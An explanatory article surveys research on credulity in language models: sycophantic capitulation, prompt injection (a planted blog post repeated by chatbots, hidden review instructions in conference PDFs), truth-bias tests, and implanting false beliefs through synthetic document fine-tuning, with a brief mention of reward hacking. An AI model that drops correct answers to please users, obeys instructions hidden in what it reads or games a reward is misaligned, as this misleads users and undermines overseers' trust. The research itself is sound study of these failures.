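# Credulity in language models: trainable trait or structural limit?

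## What does it mean to call a language model credulous?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training and surrounding software. A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces an answer: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, and any documents or web pages that the software has fetched. A model is credulous if it accepts claims or obeys instructions in its context more readily than their source warrants. Researchers have recorded three behaviours that fit this description.

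Deference is a model's shift towards a claim that was already in its context before it answered. In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, placing himself first and citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Futurism reported that less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude was not. A day is too short for a post to enter a model's training data, so the text almost certainly reached the models through a web search.

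A model capitulates when it drops an answer it has already given after the user objects. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user tell seven models that a correct answer was wrong and ask for a particular incorrect one instead, without giving a reason. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in late 2024, switched to the wrong answer in 99% of these conversations. When the user only asked it to double-check, it abandoned a correct answer in 4%. Capitulation and deference to the user's stated view are usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user even when that makes the answer less accurate.

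In a prompt injection, a model follows an instruction placed in text that it was only supposed to read. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning used this in 2026 to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. In the PDF of every submitted paper, they hid an instruction for any model that read the file to include two phrases, drawn from a list of 170,000, in its review. The reviewers had not asked for these phrases. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models complied more than 80% of the time in trials shortly before the deadline, and that the method exposed 795 reviews.

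There is evidence that these are not three symptoms of one trait. In another experiment, Basta and colleagues made the same seven models act as customer-support agents, under a policy that allowed a change of email address only after a system message had confirmed the customer's identity. Llama 3.3 70B, which had given up nearly every correct answer under pressure, did not make a single unauthorised change in 960 conversations. Four of the other six models also made none. A model can therefore give up correct answers under pressure and still refuse to take unauthorised actions. Because the pressure came from the customer and not from a hidden instruction, the experiment does not show how prompt injection relates to the other two behaviours.

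### How a model is built and what it reads

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, developers run a neural network over an enormous body of mostly human writing and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. To write, it picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer or more questions, because both patterns occur in the text it learned from.

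Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, usually in two stages. The first, instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues the training on example requests paired with good responses. The second, preference training, pushes the model towards responses that people, or a program standing in for them, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) sets out and tests the influential view that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches format and style. Some developers publish a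 checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage, so outsiders can see at which stage a behaviour appears.

When someone uses the finished model, the software joins everything in the context into one sequence, with no separate input for commands. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this sequence as a single continuous stream that holds system instructions, user queries, earlier dialogue, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning. The network processes the stream in several dozen layers. Each layer computes an internal state for every position, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on all the earlier ones. The next token comes from the state at the last position.

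The software divides the stream with role tags, which label each stretch of text by its source. Ye and colleagues describe what each tag is meant to convey. Text under a user tag comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. Text under an assistant tag is the model's own earlier output, and text under a reasoning tag is its own working, which it should trust and act on. A tool tag marks outside content, such as a web page, that the model should take into account but never obey. System text takes priority over user text. But the tags are themselves tokens in the stream, and they carry authority only to the extent that training has taught the network to treat the text around them differently.

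### When giving way is the right response

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) notes that a patient who changes their mind on hearing a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic. Its sycophancy test centers on questions where a user is unlikely to know anything the model does not. Outside such tests, what a user or a document asserts is often evidence, and a model would be wrong to ignore it.

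Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the proper adjustment. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%, so the odds for A are 9 to 1. A source that is right 80% of the time then says B. The source would say B with probability 0.8 if B were correct and 0.2 if A were, so its statement is four times as likely if B is correct. We therefore divide the odds for A by four, from 9 to 2.25, which leaves A at about 69%. The model should be less sure of A but still give it as the answer.

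If the model had started at 70% confidence in A, its odds would have been 2.33, and dividing by four would give 0.58. The probability of A would then be about 37%, so the model should change its answer. With two options and a source whose errors are independent of the model's, the model should switch when the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence. Both conditions matter. If the user and the model picked up the same mistake from the same web page, the user's claim adds almost no evidence. And on a four-option question, where a mistaken source might have named any of three wrong answers, an 80% reliable source that names B can justify dividing the odds of A against B by twelve.

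A model is credulous when a claim moves it further than this calculation supports. A changed answer is therefore poor evidence of credulity on its own, since it depends on both how hard the claim pushed and how large a lead the original answer had. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, on a logarithmic scale where division becomes subtraction. In the example above, the source's push is 1.39 both times, but the lead is 2.20 in the first case and 0.85 in the second, so the answer changes only in the second. Inflating a model's confidence in its answers will therefore make it look resistant to persuasion, even if it weighs each claim exactly as before.

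To find the excess, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for their probabilities before and after seeing some evidence, and for how likely that evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. From these answers they computed what each model's updated probability should have been. They also attributed the same opinion either to a named third party or to the user. All six models tested moved further toward the opinion when it was attributed to the user, but the amounts varied widely, with the odds rising by about 7% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and more than tripling in a very small Llama model. Nothing in the prompts indicated that the user was better informed than the third party, so the extra movement has no obvious justification.

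Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found the same preference for the user over a neutral third party in more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. But the models followed a false claim far more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often still when the prompt described the source as more accurate in the past. Telling the model that only an independent grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. The label "people-pleasing" therefore looks too narrow, since the models seem to be weighing evidence but giving it the wrong weights. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging such updates, without suggesting that models compute it. They judge an update by the support available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a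 wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true.

### Discernment and the acceptance threshold

Two models can accept the same number of false claims for different reasons. One may have poor discernment, which is the ability to separate true claims from false ones, or legitimate instructions from illegitimate ones. The other may have good discernment but still accept almost anything because it has a low acceptance threshold, which is the amount of evidence a model needs before it accepts a claim or follows an instruction. To measure both, an experimenter has to offer the model true claims as well as false ones.

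Basta and colleagues did this with questions that each model consistently got right and others that it consistently got wrong. The user then pressed for a wrong answer to the first kind and the correct answer to the second, using the same wording for both. The table gives their results for a user who claimed expertise, for example "I'm a licensed professional in this field". The sceptical instruction told the model to re-check its answer when a user insisted or claimed status, and to keep the answer if the check supported it. Hedged or partial agreement counts as rejection.

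| Model | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% | 93% | 61% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna, sceptical instruction | 1% | 99% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 3% | 99% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, sceptical instruction | 11% | 89% | 38% | 62% |

GPT-6 Luna accepted true claims about nine times as often as false ones, so it has some discernment. The sceptical instruction lowered both rates, as a higher threshold for accepting claims would, and a threshold set too high makes the model reject valid corrections from the user. Without the instruction, Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly every claim, so its acceptance rates could not show whether it had any discernment. With the instruction, it accepted fewer claims, and a modest difference appeared between its acceptance rates for true and false ones.

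Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, quantifies this distinction. Let H be the share of true claims accepted, F the share of false claims accepted, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Discernment is then d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A model that treats true and false claims alike has a d′ of zero, and a higher c means greater reluctance to accept claims. For GPT-6 Luna, the sceptical instruction raised c from 0.60 to 1.40, while d′ went from 1.75 to 1.86, a change well within the margin of error. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same measures to actions, where H is the rate of acting when one should and F is the rate of acting when one should not. In that form, they also suit prompt injection.

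The d′ figures may overstate how well the model recognizes a good correction. The true claims in this experiment all concerned questions the model had got wrong, and a model may be less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. It could therefore have accepted some corrections only because it was unsure of its answer.

A model can also be able to detect false claims and still accept them. Across six models and more than a million trials, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models reliably spotted fabricated statistics when they examined a source in isolation, but treated the same kind of statistic as valid when combining several sources. Laubrock similarly found that a simple classifier could use the internal states of six base models to tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even when the statements contained a negation, yet several of the models didn't use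 this information in their answers. Post-training fixed those answers. A model that accepts a false claim may therefore already have the knowledge it needs and only have to make better use of it when it writes.

### Three explanations and their predictions

The source of the credulity is disputed. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026) write that scientists do not know how much of the problem is inherent in how language models work and how much comes from deficient training. They regard the eagerness to please as a training choice. They are less sure about prompt injection, and doubt whether anyone can make a model immune while trusted commands and untrusted text pass through the same channel.

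If pretraining on human text causes the behaviour, base models should show it before any rater has rewarded them for being agreeable. But a base model has not been trained to hold a conversation, so it may handle the chat format poorly. To separate the effects of format from those of training, Yao and colleagues ran base models in the chat format of their post-trained versions, and the post-trained versions in the plain format. They also compared models at equal leads, since a base model with only a small lead for its answer will change it more often under the same pressure.

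If post-training causes credulous behaviour, that behaviour should be weak or absent in the base model, appear at a later checkpoint, and vary with the data and methods the developer used. The cleanest comparison is between two models post-trained differently from the same base, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 8B. Any difference in credulity between them must have arisen during post-training.

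If credulity has an architectural cause, it should persist across all training methods and model sizes, and it should change when the architecture does, for instance when a designer gives instructions and data separate paths into the network. Persistence alone is weak evidence, though. Nearly all the models in these studies share a basic design and were trained on human writing, so either could explain a behaviour they have in common. Telling the two apart requires changing the design while keeping the training text fixed, or the reverse.

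The causes can also combine. Pretraining might teach a network to weigh claims by their source, and preference training might then teach it to give more weight to whatever the user says. The single input stream might also limit how well the network can learn to tell a user's request from a web page that imitates one, however much it is trained. The behaviour would then be present in the base model and stronger after preference training, and removing one cause would reduce it but not eliminate it.

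"Trainable" needs a definition for the same reason. It can mean that training reduces a behaviour, or that training can remove it. The difference matters much more for prompt injection than for mistaken facts, because a low error rate is about all we expect from any source of facts, while an attacker can keep trying. An injection with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

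## Are language models more trusting than people?

People tend to believe what others tell them, and language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. If models are credulous in the way people are, that text is an obvious possible cause. Psychologists typically test for this tendency by showing someone a mix of honest and dishonest statements and asking which are which. Researchers have given versions of this test to several generations of models.

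The communication researcher Timothy Levine uses truth-default theory to explain why people tend to believe each other. In his summary, people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and others believe them unless something, such as a known motive to lie, triggers suspicion. Until then, the possibility of a lie does not come to mind. Levine at first attributed this to lazy or flawed thinking, but now considers it useful, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he adds that nobody could cope with assessing every piece of information they receive.

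When most statements are honest and lies are hard to detect, a listener is right more often by believing everyone than by trying to spot lies. Suppose that 90% of statements are honest and that a listener's impression of whether someone is lying is right 55% of the time, which is typical of people and slightly better than chance. When a speaker seems dishonest, the chance that they are honest falls only from 90% to about 88%. A listener who always believes people will be right 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one who follows their impressions.

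### Telling lies from honest statements

Researchers usually measure truth bias as the share of statements that a judge calls truthful, and treat anything above 50% as a bias. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared nearly 1,000 such judgments from people and models. People called 59–64% of statements truthful, depending on the prompt, while the models called 67–99% truthful. The models were GPT-3.5, an early version of Google's Bard, and GPT-4 through the ChatSonic service, so the result applies to chatbots from about 2023.

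The wide range for the models comes from the wording of the question. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reproduces the breakdown. When asked neutrally whether the writer was lying, the models called 99% of statements truthful and caught 1% of the lies. When the prompt said that half of the statements were lies, they called 67% truthful and caught 45% of the lies. The same information reduced the share of statements that people called truthful only from 64% to 59%. Much of the models' extreme trust therefore came from an assumption about how often people lie, which changed when the prompt corrected it.

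Barkett and colleagues then ran the test on eight newer models, using 200 hotel reviews, half honest and half fake. They used three prompts: a neutral question, one that raised the possibility of deception, and one that gave the true proportion of fakes. Four of the models were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The table gives the results for the neutral question. Its last two columns show discernment and threshold, as defined in the previous section. A more negative threshold means the model more readily calls a review honest.

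| Judge | Honest reviews called honest | Fake reviews called honest | Discernment (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 75% | 41% | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 86% | 47% | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 95% | 90% | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 96% | 93% | 0.3 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 90% | 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 67% | 1.0 | −0.9 |
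| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 56% | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 48% | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| People (Markowitz and Hancock) | 66% | 61% | 0.1 | −0.4 |

R1 and o4-mini called almost every review honest, so they did very well on honest reviews and very badly on fakes. Barkett and colleagues describe this pattern as sycophantic. But the prompts contained no user opinion for a model to agree with, so the models seem better described as having a low threshold for calling a review honest.

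GPT-4.1 was just as lenient, and its accuracy of 54.5% was barely higher than R1's 52.5%. But of the 11 reviews it called deceptive, ten were fake. Those are small numbers, but its d′ was also 0.9 and 1.3 under the other two prompts, close to o3's range. GPT-4.1 could apparently tell the reviews apart about as well as o3 but needed much stronger signs to call one fake.

According to the abstract of *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, reasoning models are less truth-biased than other models but more so than people. In the three pairs of models matched by developer, the reasoning models averaged 59% truthful judgments, against 71% for the others. But not every reasoning model was more truth-biased than people. Under the neutral question, o3 called 57.5% of reviews truthful, against 64% for people. When the prompt gave the true proportion of fakes, the figures were 56.5% for o3, 39% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet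 and 59% for people. The human figures come from the earlier study, which included other kinds of statements, so small differences mean little.

A model's truth bias also depends on how the question is worded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of the reviews truthful under the neutral question and 29% when the prompt raised the possibility of deception. Its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5% because it also rejected most of the honest reviews.

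How trusting a model is also depends on the kind of statement. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. It rated 71.7% of those who described their feelings about friends as truthful, but more than three quarters of those questioned about cheating as lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one experiment the model identified 85.8% of the lies and only 19.5% of the honest statements. With a realistic share of liars, its accuracy dropped to 15.9% on interviews where people score above 70%, because most of the people it judged to be lying were honest. In his experiments with people, which go back to 1990, Levine has never found a bias towards disbelief.

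*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, alongside GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, descriptions of friends, court trials and interviews about cheating. In each run, the instructions described one of seven theories about how liars give themselves away, and half of the runs also included passages from the research literature. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time and judged the statement truthful 58.3% of the time.

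These figures are weak evidence of how trusting the models are by default, even though they resemble human results. About 59% of the statements were honest, so the models did not call statements truthful more often than they should have. Even the "baseline" runs included a theory in the instructions, so 58.3% is an average over seven sets of advice. The models called 32% of statements truthful under the theory that liars avoid details someone could check, and 88% under Levine's theory.

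The choice of theory affected accuracy far less, with averages from 51% to 59%. Calling every statement truthful would have been slightly more accurate than the models were under any of the theories. The text contained so little to separate honest statements from lies that the models' verdicts mostly reflected the prompt's rule for doubtful cases.

### Telling true claims from false ones

Models have a large advantage over people in judging claims about vaccines or politics. A judge may already know whether such a claim is true, whereas a hotel review gives a judge almost nothing to check. *Misinformation Detection by AI Chatbots and Humans* reports two experiments that compared 15 chatbots with 2,461 people, one on political claims and one on vaccine claims. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before they collected the data.

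The chatbots separated true claims from false ones much more accurately than Democrats, Republicans, or any group defined by its attitude towards vaccines. They were also more accurate than the pooled judgments of many people, which come close to the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. But many chatbots were as biased as people towards accepting or rejecting claims regardless of their truth, and many favoured claims with a particular slant. The chatbots also differed widely from one another, so their average is a poor guide to whether a particular one is more trusting than a person.

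Models do best on familiar falsehoods. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven myths tested, even when the user posed as a convinced believer. Common myths attract many published rebuttals, which these models had probably seen in training. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, describes a harder test in which 15 language models predicted PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 political claims. The models had trouble matching the ratings without curated evidence. However, PolitiFact uses a six-point scale, so a model can recognise that a claim is false and still choose the wrong rating.

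Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven language models in long conversations that repeated false statements. Kelley reports in *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, as one would expect if they were less confident in their answers there. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so asking them only once would have produced either result by chance.

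The Arizona study's ranking of models by how easily they were persuaded is less reliable. DeepSeek R1 ranked as the most persuadable mainly because it often answered with sarcasm, which the researchers could not interpret consistently. The study also compared models only with each other, so it cannot show whether a person would resist longer in the same conversation.

### When nobody asks for a verdict

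In Levine's theory, the truth default is the state in which a person has not thought about the possibility of a lie. Asking "Is this person lying?" ends that state, so most of the experiments above measure what a judge does once it has a reason to be suspicious. Markowitz and Hancock also gave GPT-4 material without asking for a verdict, and its responses showed no suspicion of deception. This is closer to the behaviour Levine describes, but it is hard to interpret, because a model that only answers the question it is given would not mention deception either, whatever it would have concluded if asked.

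Other experiments first confirm that a model knows a claim is false, then give it a task that assumes the claim is true. *When Helpfulness Backfires* used requests that made sense only if a drug's brand name and generic name referred to different medicines. The models could match these names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 70B refused only 21. When told they could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 and GPT-4 refused 32. This permission contained no information about drugs, so the models had been failing to use knowledge they already had.

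QOSHE's *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows* (2026) describes a study of films and novels in which five leading models showed a similar gap. Each model produced true and false statements about a work and checked them in a separate conversation. The researchers then included a false statement in a casual remark, for instance by saying how much they loved a scene that does not exist. According to Stuff (2026), which carried the same article, models sometimes accepted a claim they had already identified as false.

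An older experiment suggests that even a model's readiness to answer "correct" is a poor guide to how easily an argument will mislead it. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) asked models to mark exam answers as correct or incorrect, with and without a misleading explanation. The explanations cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from nearly 70% to about 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

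The researchers then altered the internal states of Llama 2 13B along a direction that earlier work had linked to sycophancy. Pushing one way made the model mark 93% of answers as correct, and pushing the other way made it mark only 8% as correct. The changes shifted the model's threshold for accepting an answer, but neither clearly made it better at resisting the misleading explanations.

### Why a shared bias does not reveal its cause

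According to Barkett and colleagues, Markowitz and Hancock thought that truth bias probably emerged while the models were learning from human language. That is plausible, but other explanations could also account for a model calling 64% of statements truthful, as people did. The model might imitate the trusting replies that people write. It might instead learn that most statements in its training text are sincere, which would be a sound conclusion about the world rather than an imitation of human gullibility. Or preference training might reward answers that avoid accusing anyone.

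In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), people and Llama 3.3 rewrote personal stories to fool an automated lie detector. Each had up to ten attempts and saw the detector's verdict after every one. Llama made 90.6% of the lies pass as truth, compared with 52.7% for people. When the task was to make true stories look like lies, people succeeded with 52.2% of them and Llama with 4.2%.

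Pfründer and colleagues say the model defaults to the truth, and suggest that training it to be helpful, honest and harmless might be why. They did not compare it with a base model, so this is untested. Part of the effect does not come from deception. When they asked Llama only to paraphrase the stories, 35.4% of the lies passed as truth after one attempt. The experiment also measures how a model writes, and a model that writes convincing lies does not necessarily believe other people's lies easily.

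The differences between models are more informative than their average resemblance to people. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini together, yet under the neutral question one called 57.5% of the reviews truthful and the other 94%. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, but R1 called 92.5% of the reviews truthful and V3 60%. That gap therefore arose in post-training, either directly or through the reasoning that post-training taught R1 to do. It is still unclear whether the tendency began in pretraining, because all the models compared had already been post-trained.

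## Why would learning to predict text teach a model to trust it?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, not for judging which statements are true, so any tendency to believe or doubt a text must be a by-product. The cooperative-text hypothesis is that models learn to trust text as a result. In most human writing, the earlier part of a text is a good guide to the later part, so a model predicts better if it relies on the earlier part.

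Suppose an article says a bridge opened in 1931 and mentions the year again further down. The bridge actually opened in 1932, and the model has seen the correct date many times. But writers rarely contradict themselves, so let's say the second mention is 1931 in 95% of such articles and 1932 in the other 5%. The usual training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that appeared. A model that gives 1931 a probability of 95% will have an average penalty of 0.20. A model that relies on its own knowledge and gives 1932 a probability of 95% will average 2.85, about 14 times as much. Training therefore pushes the model to repeat the article's mistake, because its task is to predict the article.

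Requests in text are also usually fulfilled. In an interview, an answer usually follows the question, and in a textbook, a solution follows the exercise. Few documents show someone reading an instruction and ignoring it because the wrong person wrote it. Records of people resisting deception are probably scarce too, since someone who recognizes a scam email usually deletes it without writing about it. In an essay for Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan argue that training in general is geared to the average case, while security depends on extreme cases.

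The hypothesis fits some kinds of credulity better than others. Training on consistent documents could explain why models defer to what they read, and training on text where requests are answered could explain why they follow instructions hidden in a web page. It is much less clear why either would make a model abandon a correct answer when a user objects. People who argue online seldom concede, so a model that imitated them should keep its answer.

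One objection is that the web is full of people who don't believe each other. Forum users quarrel, fact-checkers quote claims to refute them, and banks publish sample scam messages as warnings. A model that always predicted agreement after a claim would predict such text badly. The training that teaches a model to repeat a consistent article should also teach it when readers tend to disbelieve what they read.

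A more defensible version of the hypothesis is that models trust text by default and learn exceptions from cues that accompany disbelief in their training text. When a false claim lacks those cues, as in a confident blog post about a hot dog championship, a model would predict that the rest of the text accepts it. Researchers can test whether models repeat or build on false claims even when they could be more accurate, and whether they learn which texts deserve less trust.

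### Copying false examples

A language model can often learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested what happens when the examples are wrong. They gave 11 models, eight of them base models, up to 40 short texts with category labels, followed by a new text to label. In the misleading version, every label was wrong in a consistent way, so positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive".

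Across 14 datasets, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, labelled an average of 66% of new texts correctly after correct examples and 37% after misleading ones. On tasks with more than two categories, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples implied, which shows that it was copying the error and not just making random errors. Random labels, or a mixture of right and wrong ones, lowered accuracy about half as much.

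The researchers then worked out what the model would have answered if it had stopped at each layer. They took each layer's internal state and applied the step that normally turns the final state into a prediction. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged sharply between layers 13 and 14, after which correct examples improved the answers and misleading ones made them worse. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy after misleading examples from 37% to 48% and lowered it by less than two percentage points after correct ones.

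Most of the damage came from the attention mechanism, which consists of many units called heads. Some heads in the later layers drew on the labels of earlier texts in the same category as the new text, and made those labels more probable. When Halawi and colleagues removed five of these heads, about 1% of the total, the accuracy gap between correct and misleading examples shrank by an average of 38.9%. Removing five random heads barely reduced it. They had picked the five using only a toy task about vegetables, sports and animals, so the heads seem to work the same way across many tasks.

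Most of these models had no post-training, so pretraining alone can evidently produce machinery for copying false information. The three instruction-tuned models behaved similarly. But copying a pattern isn't always credulous. If 40 examples in a row contain the same systematic error, the 41st probably will too, so a model that continues the pattern is predicting well. The size of the effect also varied. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, switching off the late layers raised accuracy after misleading examples only from 45% to 46%. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

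### Beliefs formed during training

A false statement in a prompt affects only that conversation, whereas one in the training data can change the model's weights and so affect every later conversation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Believe It or Not* using synthetic document fine-tuning. To teach Llama 3.3 70B a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true. Another language model turned the description into about 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all written as if the claim were true. They then trained Llama to predict these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

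The researchers did this with 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Some were about recent events, such as a golfer turning down a rival league. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. For comparison, the researchers also tried to instil the claims by using a persuasive system prompt and by directly editing the weights associated with a fact.

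A model can repeat a claim without treating it as true elsewhere, so Slocum and colleagues used three tests of how deeply a model believed it. The first, generality, measured whether the model used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents usually applied the false claim, as did models that had only received the prompt, but directly edited models mostly did not.

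The second test measured robustness. The researchers told the models that they had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, but those trained on the documents generally didn't, except for some of the egregious claims. The trained models often defended the claim by citing details from the invented world. Extra reasoning made little difference. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, at most about 10% of the reasoning traces changed position partway through.

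The third test used classifiers that read a model's internal states. A classifier trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones usually labeled the implanted claims true and the real facts false. A stricter version, run on a smaller Llama model, looked specifically for differences between implanted falsehoods and genuine facts. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieves it, because synthetic documents may leave other traces.

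These beliefs were not always coherent. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Even a belief that passes such tests may not shape later behaviour as intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted the tests to claims about reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. It found that implanting beliefs did not prevent models from becoming more broadly misaligned after they learned to reward hack.

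### Why warnings had so little effect

If models weighed training documents as a careful reader would, a notice that a document is fake should stop them from believing it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of exactly which claims were false. They also tried having the model pretend that the claims were true. The table shows how much of the false belief remained after training, with the warnings removed.

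| Added to the training text | False belief after training |
|---|---|
| Notice that the document is fake | Weaker for egregious claims, little changed for others |
| Notice listing the false claims | Weaker for egregious claims, little changed for others |
| Instruction to pretend, in documents | Absent for egregious claims, weaker on one test for others |
| Instruction to pretend, in chats | Absent for all claims |

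When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warnings and identified the documents as false. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated many of the documents as highly synthetic, yet it still came to believe the claims when trained on them. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing the technique made no difference either.

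The training objective suggests a reason. After the notice, the document still states that cakes bake at 450°F, and the model lowers its penalty by making those words more probable, not by treating the claim as false. Surprisingly, the change carries over to the model's own answers, where there is no notice. The egregious claims may be an exception because they contradict so much of what the model has already learned. The probability the original model gave a false claim predicted how well training would instill the claim, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most tests.

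The effect of pretence is harder to explain. Chat format alone wasn't enough, because notices inside chats also weakened only the egregious beliefs. Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend puts the model into a role, and that training then changes how it plays the role but not what it says in its normal character. A more mundane possibility is that the model could have copied the answers from its prompt, since the instruction in the chats included the full false description, and so had little to learn from training. But copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the longer notice also contained a summary of the false claims and did not have this effect.

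Pretence seems to make a similar difference in prompts. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini usually kept to this identity even after they told it to stop role-playing. When the prompt told it to pretend to be Qwen, or gave it a much less plausible identity, it readily went back to being Gemini. Smith and colleagues conclude that a plausible prompt may actually change a model's beliefs, although they infer this only from its answers. Beliefs that come from a prompt also usually give way under pressure more easily than beliefs learned from synthetic documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found this even after training models to believe what the prompt told them.

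These results support only part of the cooperative-text hypothesis. They show that training on documents can implant a false belief even when the model can identify the documents as unreliable. But the experiment started with an assistant that had already been through post-training, so it doesn't show how pretraining teaches a model to treat text. And most of the documents agreed with one another, unlike web pages on a disputed question.

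### Learning which sources to trust

A model trained on conflicting documents could benefit from knowing which kind tends to be right. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, give the example of a Wikipedia article, which is probably more useful than a 4chan post for predicting other text. They used two invented sources to test whether a model could discover such a difference on its own.

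Each source was a random string of six characters, placed in front of statements that matched made-up names to famous people, such as "xyz" meaning Cleopatra. The training data also contained questions about the made-up names, with answers that fitted the reliable source's statements but never the unreliable source's. If the Cleopatra statement came from the reliable source, for example, the answer to a question about xyz's occupation would be queen. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new statements from both sources, without questions, and then tested what it had learned about the new names.

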